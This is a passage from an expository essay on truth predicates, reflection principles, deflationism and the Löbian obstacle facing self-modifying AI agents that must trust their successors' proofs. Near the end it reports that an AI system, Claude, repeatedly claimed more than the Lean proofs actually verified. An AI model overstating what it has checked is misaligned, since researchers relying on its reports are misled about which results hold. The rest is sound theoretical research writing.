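Other modest-looking additions to the clauses have the same strength, such as the principle that a true disjunction of any finite length has at least one true part. Adding the converse, that a disjunction is true whenever one of its parts is, keeps the theory conservative.

### A set theory with a truth predicate and no consistency proof

Set theory provides a second example in which a truth predicate is not enough to prove consistency. ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Gödel–Bernays theory (GB) extends ZF to describe classes as well as sets, as Morse–Kelley set theory does. In 1950, Andrzej Mostowski showed that GB can define truth for the sentences of ZF. That year, he and Ilse Novak also showed that GB is conservative over ZF, so if ZF is consistent, GB does not prove that it is. The proof takes a model of ZF in which a given sentence is false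 and adds the collections that formulas define in the model as classes. This gives a model of GB in which the sentence is still false.

In *The Mostowski Bridge*, Enayat (2025) explains how both results can hold. A formula's depth is how deeply its parts are nested. A class is a truth class for depth k if it sorts all sentences of depth k or less according to the clauses. Mostowski's formula counts a sentence as true if it belongs to some truth class for its depth or a greater one. GB proves that there is a truth class for depth 1, and that if there is one for depth k, there is one for depth k + 1. Repeating the second step reaches the depth of any particular sentence, so for each sentence, GB proves that the sentence holds if and only if it is true.

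To conclude that every depth has a truth class, GB would need induction on the statement "there is a truth class for depth k". This statement begins with "there is a class", and GB lacks some induction axioms of that form. Enayat describes models of GB in which the natural numbers include infinite ones but only the ordinary numbers have truth classes. In these models, Mostowski's formula works for every actual sentence, but not for the infinite "sentences" that a general proof would have to cover. GB therefore cannot even prove that all the axioms of ZF are true. If A adds the statement that every number has a truth class to GB, the resulting theory proves that all the theorems of ZF are true and that ZF is consistent.

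GB's truth predicate is a defined formula. If A instead adds True to ZF as a primitive word, the missing axioms are different. "Whatever follows logically from true sentences is true" is conservative over ZF, though not over PA. Cieśliński's argument works for PA because logic can derive any given case of an induction axiom. It doesn't work for ZF's replacement axioms, which state that if a formula pairs each member of a set with one object, those objects also form a set. "Every replacement axiom is true" is also conservative over ZF. The two principles prove that ZF is consistent only when combined.

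A much stronger option is to allow True in the replacement axioms. *Tarskian truth theories over set theory (2026)* credits Richard Montague and Robert Vaught with the first major result about the resulting theory. This result strengthens the theorem that given sentences have the same truth values in some sets as in the whole universe.

### Whether agents need the word

Philosophers disagree about what these results mean for deflationism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) describes it as the view that it is a mistake to try to say what truth consists in. Many deflationists hold that "true" is useful only for making general statements, such as A's note about its archive.

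Shapiro (1998), in *Proof and Truth*, and Jeffrey Ketland a year later argued that a deflationist's axioms for truth should be conservative, since a mere device for generalising shouldn't let us prove new facts about numbers. In a later mailing-list exchange, *Deflationism and the Godel phenomena*, Ketland (2005) adds a second condition, that adding axioms for truth to a theory should let us prove that all its theorems are true. No axioms can meet both conditions over PA, because this second condition, known as global reflection, implies Con(PA), which PA can't prove. Ketland thinks an adequate theory must meet the second condition, and concludes that deflationary theories are inadequate.

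Neil Tennant replied that an agent can express its trust in PA without using the word "true", by adopting reflection principles such as local reflection. He argued that someone willing to assert any sentence they have proved should also be willing to assert any sentence they have shown to be provable.

Franzen (2005), in the same exchange, objects that this does not justify the instance of reflection for 0 = 1, which implies that PA is consistent. Someone may be willing to assert 0 = 1 if they find it provable, but that gives them no reason to think it is unprovable. Tennant (2005) answers by deriving the consistency of PA from reflection, but Franzen had asked what justifies reflection itself.

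Franzen's objection is hard to answer because Tennant's argument supports only the rule that lets A assert P once it has established that PA proves P, not the stronger axiom scheme. Willingness to follow this rule can't be a reason to accept Con(PA). Ketland suggests that Tennant's reasoner tacitly assumes its own consistency or soundness.

Tennant also says that he aimed only to justify asserting the Gödel sentence, and not, as Ketland assumed, the claim that all theorems of PA are true. He has a good case, because the arithmetical consequences of the clauses plus global reflection are exactly the sentences A can prove by adding uniform reflection to PA finitely many times. A can therefore prove those sentences without the word "true", though it needs the word to state in one sentence why it trusts PA.

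Cieśliński thinks Tennant's reply still leaves deflationists with a problem. If "true" is for making general statements, a deflationist should be able to prove basic ones, such as "every logical truth is true", and no conservative theory can do this. He suggests that deflationists apply Tennant's method to logic instead of PA. A would adopt the clauses and also trust logic when it is applied to formulas that contain True. For each number n, logic proves that if F(0) holds and F passes from each number to the next, then F(n) holds. Uniform reflection for logic lets A conclude this for all n at once, which is induction for F. A therefore gets induction for formulas that contain True, in addition to the clauses, just by trusting logic. In *The innocence of truth*, Cieśliński also asks whether deflationists are committed to conservativeness at all.

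### Whether accepting a theory commits an agent to its soundness

The dispute led to the more general question of what else people are committed to when they accept a theory. According to the implicit commitment thesis, they are committed to certain statements that the theory cannot prove, such as its consistency or reflection principles. If so, A did not really take on a new belief when it adopted Con(PA).

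*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) studies an argument that derives uniform reflection from two weaker requirements. The first is that an agent's commitments should not depend on which of two lists of axioms it uses, if elementary reasoning shows that both have the same theorems. The second is that an agent should accept general statements that its axioms hold, not only each axiom individually. Neither requirement alone takes A beyond PA, but together they do. For any numbers p and n, PA proves "if p codes a proof of F(n), then F(n)". If p does code such a proof, PA proves F(n), and if it doesn't, PA can verify that with a finite check. A can therefore add all these sentences to its axioms without changing what it proves. If A then accepts that they hold for all p and n, it has accepted uniform reflection for PA.

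An agent could accept each axiom without accepting the general statement that they all hold. Some positions in the philosophy of mathematics give reasons for this caution. *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core* mentions William Tait's finitism, Daniel Isaacson's view of PA, and Edward Nelson's ultrafinitism, each of which treats a particular theory as a natural stopping point. It argues that accepting a theory commits an agent only to a fixed core of minimal soundness requirements, which even these positions can allow. On this account, accepting the theory is compatible with stronger reflection principles but doesn't automatically commit the agent to them.

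Others ask what entitles an agent to take the step. *Reflecting on believability* notes that people often call it irrational to accept a theory but not its consistency, and argues that this claim needs a philosophical justification. Horsten (2021) holds in *On Reflection* that reflecting on a theory one accepts can give warranted belief in new principles without justifying them. That would let A trust Con(PA) without arguing from something more certain. But C could make a similar claim about its own theory, which is unsound, so such an account has to explain why some theories deserve acceptance.

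### Sentences that contain "true"

So far, A can't call its own remarks about truth true. In Tarski's approach, A adds a second predicate that also applies to sentences containing True, then a third that applies to sentences containing the first two, and so on through the finite levels and further ordinals. If each predicate has its own clauses and induction, the theory at each level proves the consistency of the theory below it. The levels are awkward in conversation because, to say that everything B has said is true, A has to choose a predicate from a higher level than any B has used, and A may not know which levels B has used.

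A could instead keep one predicate and accept True('P') ↔ P for every sentence of the extended language except those that cause contradictions. This fails because equivalences that are individually consistent can still be false or conflict with each other. Vann McGee showed in 1992 that a single one can decide any arithmetical sentence that PA leaves open, such as ¬Con(PA). The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that is equivalent to "D is true if and only if ¬Con(PA)". If A also accepts "D is true if and only if D", then D holds exactly when D and ¬Con(PA) have the same truth value, which is possible only if ¬Con(PA) holds. A would then have accepted ¬Con(PA), which is C's axiom, while apparently only stating what "true" means.

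Saul Kripke's theory, from 1975, builds up the true sentences in stages instead:

1. Start with the true equations and the negations of the false ones.
2. Add a complex sentence once its parts settle it. "P or Q" becomes true when either part does, and "for every x, F(x)" becomes true when all its instances do.
3. Add "P is true" once P is true, and "P is not true" once ¬P is true.
4. Continue through the ordinals until a stage adds nothing new. The result is a fixed point.

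"0 = 0" enters at the start, "'0 = 0' is true" enters later, and the statement that this second sentence is true enters after that. The liar sentence L is equivalent to "L is not true", so it could enter only after ¬L had, and ¬L could enter only after L had. Neither ever enters, so neither is true. Starting with additional sentences can lead to other fixed points, of which there are infinitely many.

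The Kripke–Feferman theory (KF) turns this construction into axioms, with induction for formulas that contain True. Its single predicate can replace Tarski's truth predicates at every level below ε₀, but "¬P is true" no longer means the same as "P is not true". If A also assumes that no sentence is true together with its negation, KF proves that L is not true. L is equivalent to that statement, so A asserts L while denying that L is true. A therefore can't move freely between asserting a sentence and calling it true, which was part of what made truth useful to it. A version of the theory with a weaker logic avoids this but proves fewer arithmetical sentences.

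The Friedman–Sheard theory keeps the rule that ¬P is true if and only if P is not, even for sentences that contain True, and lets A infer "P is true" from a proof of P and vice versa. All its arithmetical theorems are correct. But it is ω-inconsistent, meaning that it proves every instance of a general statement about True and also refutes the statement itself. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) argues that trusting a set of truth principles requires them to be consistent with their own reflection principles. The Friedman–Sheard theory is not, because uniform reflection would let A prove the general statement that the theory refutes. An agent that extends its axioms by reflecting on them therefore has a particular reason to avoid this theory.

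### Demski's objection

Demski raised a more general difficulty in "A General Theory", a December 2008 post on the same blog as *Back to AI*. He argued that every theory of truth for a language that can express claims about the truth of its own sentences leaves some sentences with a status that the theory cannot express. In the most common case, the theory can express that a sentence is true or that it is false, but not that it is neither. Someone who defends the theory by calling such sentences "undefined" is describing their status with a term that the theory lacks.

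KF partly avoids this, since A can write "neither L nor ¬L is true" in its language and, with the extra assumption, prove it. But in Kripke's construction that sentence is not true either. So A's description of the liar isn't true by A's own theory of truth, which is close to what Demski had in mind.

Demski's remedy was to add the missing label. He called the sentences that the theory leaves out "1-meaningless" and extended the theory of truth to a language with this word. The new language has its own gap, which A can call "2-meaningless", and so on, with one label for every ordinal. Demski first thought this left no gap, because a final one would need an ordinal greater than all the others. But he then considered the sentence "This sentence is either false or some type of meaningless." The phrase "some type of meaningless" covers all the labels at once, which no language in the series can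 do, because each has only the labels up to some ordinal.

He considered banning such phrases, but stating the ban requires mentioning all the ordinals together, which the ban forbids. He also considered letting the sentence be both true and false, but expected that theory to have new gaps. Starting another series of labels above all the ordinals would require something larger than every ordinal, which is impossible. He concluded that his theory "almost works".

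The objection matters for an agent that wants one word for the truth of everything it can say, including what it says about truth. It does not affect A's use of "true" for arithmetic. Kripke's construction makes every arithmetical sentence or its negation true, so none of the sentences that A, B and C disagree about needs a further label.

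## When one agent must trust what another has proved

So far, the worst result of A confusing "provable" with "true" has been a contradiction in its notes. The confusion matters more when proofs decide what an agent does. Suppose A runs a chemical plant and wants to build a successor that thinks faster and will find plans A would never think of. A can't check those plans in advance, but it can require the successor to prove that an action is safe before taking it. To approve this successor, A has to infer "the action is safe" from "the successor proves that the action is safe".

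Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They say that agents tile if each approves a successor of much the same kind, as a tile repeats across a floor. The parent follows the same rule as the successor, so it builds the successor only if it can prove that doing so is safe. Under their "Vingean principle", as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport restate it in *Understanding Trust* (2025), the parent may be unable to predict what the successor will do. Its trust must then come from general facts about how the successor decides.

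### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

The successor chooses an act b from a finite list, and Safe(b) means that the plant stays safe if the successor does b. Agent A reasons in a theory T, and the successor reasons in a theory S.

1. A reads the successor's program and proves in T that it does b only after finding a proof of Safe(b) in S.
2. So if the successor does b, then Prov_S('Safe(b)').
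3. To conclude that the plant stays safe, A needs Prov_S('Safe(b)') → Safe(b) for every b on the list.

If S is the same theory as T, these conditionals are instances of local reflection for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves them only if it already proves Safe(b) for every act on the list. If one of the acts is dangerous, such as opening the wrong valve, T would have to prove a falsehood. If T does prove them all safe, A doesn't need the rule.

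The obstacle concerns only proofs that A hasn't seen. If the successor hands over a finished proof that opening valve 7 is safe, A can check it line by line. But if A had to check every plan this way, the successor would never take over. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a LessWrong post, points out that the obstacle also arises when an agent reasons about its own future behaviour, so A can't avoid it by keeping the job. Tomorrow A will act on proofs it hasn't found yet, and today it can't prove that their conclusions will be true.

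A can approve a successor with a weaker theory. If T is PA plus local reflection for PA, it proves every conditional in step 3 for a successor that uses PA. But that successor can't approve another one that uses PA. An agent that starts with a hundred rounds of reflection can arrange a hundred handovers, each to a weaker theory. Starting at stage ω lets A choose any finite stage for its first successor, however high, but the handovers still end, because no path down a well-ordered list goes on forever.

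Agents that extend their axioms move to stronger theories. A adopted Con(PA) without a proof because it trusted PA. A parent that may act only on proofs can't do this. Letting each successor add a reflection axiom before starting work doesn't help, since A would have to prove in advance that the enlarged theory is sound, and that theory is stronger than A's own.

### Handovers without a countdown

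One of the ways Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft describes for each agent to approve a successor uses an endless series of theories S₀, S₁, S₂, .... Let Z(n) state that n does not code a proof of a contradiction from ZFC. Each Sₙ consists of PA and, for every sentence P, the axiom "if Z(n), and Sₙ₊₁ proves P, then P". If ZFC is consistent, PA can verify Z(n) for any particular n by a finite check, so Sₙ proves local reflection for Sₙ₊₁. An agent that uses S₀ can therefore approve one that uses S₁, which can approve one that uses S₂, and so on without end.

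This looks as if it should be inconsistent, because every theory relies on the next and there is no last one to start from. The reason it isn't is rather odd:

1. Suppose, inside ZFC, that some number m codes a proof of a contradiction from ZFC. Then Z(m) is false, so the extra axioms of Sₘ never apply, and Sₘ proves only what PA proves.
2. Sₘ is therefore sound. So is the theory before it, and so on back to S₀.
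3. ZFC thus proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then S₀ is consistent".
4. If S₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this by checking the contradiction, and would then prove its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem it does not, so S₀ is consistent.

The argument shows that the theories are consistent, which is weaker than showing that they are sound. Consistency is enough for some goals. A consistent extension of PA proves no false Π₁ sentence, so the successor will not wrongly prove "the plant never explodes", if that is a claim about a computation that runs forever. But "someone will repair the leak" is a Σ₁ sentence, and a consistent theory can prove a false Σ₁ sentence, as C's theory does. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a line of agents that each leave the leak for the next to repair.

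Another construction, by Benja Fallenstein, lets every agent use the same theory F. F extends PA with a symbol k for an unspecified number and, for each formula P(x), the axiom that if k is above 0 and F proves P(k), then P(k − 1). If k is 0, these axioms are trivially true, so whatever F proves about k holds of 0. The axioms are therefore also true when k is 1, so whatever F proves about k holds of 1. The same reasoning extends to every number.

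Suppose A wants to prove that the plant will stay safe for the next k steps. Its successor will act only on a proof in F that the plant stays safe for k steps from when the successor takes over. Given that such a proof exists, A can conclude from its own axioms that the plant stays safe for k − 1 steps after the takeover. The handover takes one step, which A has already checked, so the total is k safe steps. The successor can reason the same way about its own successor.

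The loss comes back if the goal doesn't mention k. When the successor proves "the plant stays safe forever", A can conclude only "if k is above 0, the plant stays safe forever". An agent that relied on A's proof in the same way would get "if k is above 1", and so on. Someone reasoning outside F can see that F is sound for every value of k, and so that the plant is safe for any number of steps, but F can't prove that about itself.

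Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concede that such methods only partly address the underlying puzzles. They extend the methods crudely to probabilities and expected utility, and leave open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed giving up certainty. No consistent theory of this kind can contain its own truth predicate, but perhaps an agent can assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences about those probabilities. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) describes how Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz. They spent the week proving that one version after another failed, and the day after the workshop was due to end, they found one that seemed to work.

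Let Pr(X) be the probability the agent actually gives to X, and let pr('X') be the expression for that probability in the agent's own language. The reflection scheme is:

If a < Pr(X) < b, then Pr(a < pr('X') < b) = 1.

The scheme applies to every sentence X and all fractions a and b. So if the agent gives X a probability of 0.42, it is certain that its probability for X lies between 0.41 and 0.43, and between 0.4199 and 0.4201. The agent knows its own probability to any precision, but the scheme doesn't require it to be certain of the exact value.

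That gap blocks the liar paradox. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence E equivalent to "pr('E') < 0.3", or informally, "you give this sentence a probability below 30%".

- If Pr(E) is below 0.3, the agent is certain that pr('E') < 0.3. It is then certain of E, so Pr(E) is 1, which is not below 0.3.
- If Pr(E) is above 0.3, the agent is certain that pr('E') > 0.3. It is then certain that E is false, so Pr(E) is 0.
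- If Pr(E) is exactly 0.3, the agent has to be certain that pr('E') is extremely close to 0.3, but not on which side it lies. It can give 30% to "slightly below" and 70% to "0.3 or slightly above", which makes its probability for E exactly 30%.

If the scheme used closed intervals, with ≤ in place of <, the agent could set both a and b to 0.3. It would then be certain that pr('E') is exactly 0.3 and therefore that E is false, and the paradox would return.

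The existence proof also needs open intervals. For any coherent assignment of probabilities, Pr, there is a collection of all the assignments that give probability 1 to the interval statements that hold of Pr. This collection is never empty, because pr is a new symbol that the starting theory has no axioms about. If Pr changes gradually towards a limit, a probability that lies strictly between a and b at the limit already lay between them shortly before. So if assignments taken from the collections along the way also approach a limit, that limit belongs to the collection for the limit of Pr. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives an assignment that belongs to its own collection, and such an assignment satisfies the scheme.

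The first draft stated this theorem only for sentences that do not contain pr. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* noticed that this made the theorem trivial, since one could give every sentence a probability of either 0 or 1. The statement was missing a prime mark. The proof covers the larger language, which includes pr, and there E rules out using only probabilities of 0 and 1.

The proof gives no way to compute the probabilities. They also violate Gaifman's condition if the starting theory includes the usual facts about real numbers. E is then equivalent to "there is an n such that pr('E') < 0.3 − 1/n", and the agent gives this sentence a probability of 30% but gives probability 0 to "pr('E') < 0.3 − 1/n" for every particular n. Since the starting theory's axioms can't contain pr, an agent that starts from ZFC can't use pr in the axioms that determine which sets exist.

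Yudkowsky says the result doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, because nobody had yet worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it. One commenter found that an agent can satisfy the scheme and still choose badly. The example uses a sentence G that is equivalent to "pr('G') < 0.1", which forces its probability to be 0.1. Option 1 pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it is worth about $9. Option 2 pays $5. An agent that is certain it will take option 2 can still believe that G would probably be true if it took option 1, which makes option 1 seem worth less than $5. This is possible because the scheme doesn't constrain the agent's beliefs conditional on an action it is certain it won't take.

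### Soundness as a belief about the logic

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the problem comes from asking for the wrong kind of assurance. Formulas have no meaning until something connects them to the world, and rules for manipulating symbols can't guarantee that the connection is right. A chess program that lacks the castling rule reasons correctly from the rules it has but still makes mistakes about real games. The post compares this to David Hume's problem of induction, which is that logic alone can't justify our expectations about what will happen.

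Under this proposal, an agent should believe that its logic L is sound instead of trying to prove it in L. The agent would start with less than full confidence, test the belief against experience, and revise L or its interpretation of L after failures. It already needs such a belief to act on its own proofs. The same belief applies to any proof in L, whoever found it, so A can accept the successor's conclusions for the same reason it accepts its own.

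A commenter objects that this produces a larger system, L plus the belief that L is sound, and this system doesn't include a belief in its own soundness. A could trust an agent that uses only L, but not one that shares A's belief about L. The post claims that adding the belief as an axiom would make the logic inconsistent. The commenter replies that this happens only if the axiom asserts the soundness of the enlarged system. Adding "L is sound" is harmless, and Tarski showed how a stronger language can define truth for L.

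The post's author answers that A needn't care what the successor believes about L, as long as the successor supplies proofs in L, and that A does not change its reasoning. The commenter replies that if A's reasoning is unchanged, A is still the agent that couldn't approve its successor.

The commenter seems to me to be right, and following the chain one step further shows why.

If A uses the belief to approve a successor that acts only on proofs in L, the handover works once, because that successor can't approve anyone using only L. If the successor also acts on the belief, it relies on more than L, and A's belief doesn't cover what it does. The countdown then returns, with one belief in place of each reflection axiom. The post argues convincingly that confidence in a logic comes from experience, not proof, but it doesn't describe an agent that hands over to its equal.

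### A machine that knows it is some machine

Whether Löb's theorem applies depends on how A describes T, the theory it trusts. It applies when A describes T arithmetically, as a particular program that lists theorems, and proves "if T proves X, then X." In epistemic arithmetic, a reasoner can use the operator K to assert "if I can prove X, then X" for every X without contradiction. Carlson proved Reinhardt's conjecture that such a reasoner can also know that it is a machine.

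*Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander 2013) describes a theory that adds one kind of axiom to epistemic arithmetic, where KX is read as "I know X". For each formula X(n), the added axiom states that some program lists exactly the numbers n for which KX(n) holds. The machine also knows all of these axioms. Carlson showed that they are all true if KX means "this theory proves X", so the machine's claims about itself are correct.

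The machine can't know which program it is. Suppose it could prove, for every X, that KX holds if and only if program number e lists X. It also proves KX → X, so it would prove "if program e lists X, then X". Since program e lists the machine's own theorems, this is local reflection for its own theory, and by Löb's theorem it would prove everything. If it knows only that some such e exists, it can't replace KX with "program e lists X".

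Carlson's result is hard to prove because of a circularity. The axiom KX → X is true only if everything the theory proves is true, and the theory's axioms include KX → X. Carlson got round this by splitting K into many operators, each for what the machine knows by a particular time, and numbering the times with ordinals up to ε₀·ω. An axiom about what the machine knows by one time then depends only on axioms about earlier times, so he could prove the axioms true in order.

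Alexander proves a weaker version using ordinals only up to ω·ω. His machine need not know that it knows what it knows, and it knows only some of the cases of "I know what follows from what I know". The simplification works because any proof mentions only finitely many points in time, so one can move the late ones to unused earlier points and the proof still holds. The machine therefore learns nothing new about earlier matters by waiting past certain limits.

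Conversely, a machine can know exactly which program it is if it does not have to know that it is truthful.

### Families of theories that describe one another

*Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) extends these results to infinitely many theories that can all refer to one another. Alexander arranges the theories in an order and first assumes that it is well-founded, meaning that it has no infinite descending chain. Under this assumption, there are two kinds of family in which every theory is true.

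| | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| States the truth of theories below it | yes | yes |
| States its own truth | no | yes |
| Identifies the programs of theories below it | yes | yes |
| Identifies its own program | yes | no, only that it has one |

In both families, "states the truth" means having an axiom "if that theory proves X, then X" for each X separately. In the first family, each theory also identifies the programs of the theories above it. The proof for this family is short. A theorem of Kleene's lets the theories refer to a program that lists all their theorems. Alexander then shows that each theory is true by assuming that the theories below it are true, which works because the order is well-founded.

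For A and its successors, the first family is the familiar countdown. A knows its own program and its successor's, but it can vouch only for successors further down. In the second family, A can vouch for a reasoner exactly like itself, but only if A refers to that reasoner as "me" and not as a program it can identify. An agent that builds a copy of itself has the copy's program, and once it recognises that program as its own, Löb's theorem applies again.

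Alexander also asks whether the order has to be well-founded. It does if the language can express facts about computable ordinals and the theories include some simple facts of this kind. Neither family then exists for an order with an endless descent. Without that extra vocabulary, some orders with endless descents do allow both families. The proof is by contradiction. If no such order worked, one could use these families to define which orders are well-founded using only arithmetic and a truth predicate for arithmetic, which is impossible. The proof therefore gives no example that an agent could use. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless series does give a definite list of theories, though with a guarantee only of consistency.

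### Trust between bounded reasoners

In 2009 Demski wondered how a system could learn Tarski's languages one after another, and he now works on when one reasoner should trust another. Demski and colleagues define trust by preference instead of proof, so that one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, though Armstrong didn't go on to show that any agent tiles.

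Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. In one version, the agent starts by choosing a complete policy, with a response to everything it might observe. If the results depend only on how the agent behaves and not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it can choose a policy that produces the same behavior without the modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since a single decision fixes everything and no later self has to earn trust.

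In the other version, the agent chooses each response separately, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere. This can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of that choice, and presses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. Such an agent would have good reason to rewrite itself, so the theorem has to assume that the agent never expects to settle for a worse outcome in this way.

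The theorem also assumes that each modification changes exactly one later response and that the agent knows the rule it will use to choose. A forced response can be no better than the best one available, and the agent expects its later self to pick the best one. The agent therefore gains nothing by forcing a response instead of leaving the choice open, even though it can't predict what its later self will pick.

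The weak point is the agent's expectation about its later self. The agent has to value "whatever I will choose" at least as highly as it would value the best choice if it knew what that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. In the logical setting, A couldn't prove that its successor's conclusions would be true, whereas the argument here nearly assumes confidence in the successor's choices. The proof also uses expectations about expectations, which need something like Christiano's scheme to avoid paradox, and nobody can compute that scheme's probabilities in practice.

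Later work tries to relax these assumptions. Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. That paper drops the special class of modifying acts that always work, and treats every act as having some chance of disrupting the agent's thinking. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims that the agent can misjudge its later choices, as long as the average error shrinks to zero as it learns. That would be a real gain, but the claim needs independent checking.

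Demski has since set decision theory aside. He supervises projects at the research programme MATS, and its *Abram Demski* gives his current question: when should one logical inductor trust another, if the first represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the second represents the progress of AI? *What comes with cheap math?*, a 2026 post from this line of work, takes its criterion for trust from *Deference Done Better*, a 2021 paper by Kevin Dorst and colleagues. Roughly, A trusts an expert if, whenever A learns that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, A's own estimate becomes at least t. Dorst and colleagues showed that this holds exactly when, for every decision, A expects to do at least as well by letting the expert decide as by deciding itself. A can meet this condition without being certain that the expert is right.

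The condition can still fail for sentences like the liar. Let X be the sentence "The expert gives X a probability below 30%." If A learns that the expert's probability for X is at least 30%, A knows that X is false, so its own estimate drops to 0 and the condition fails. Garrabrant and colleagues handled a similar case, an inductor's trust in its own future prices, by replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one.

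The new results are provisional. The post's author worked on them with Anson Berns and had an AI system, Claude, produce much of the mathematics and check it in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. The author had not yet read the Lean proofs, or even the theorem statements, and had several times found large gaps between what Claude claimed and what Lean had verified. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to judge whether those assumptions describe humans and AI systems. The author lists several ways they don't yet, including that the model ignores self-fulfilling predictions.
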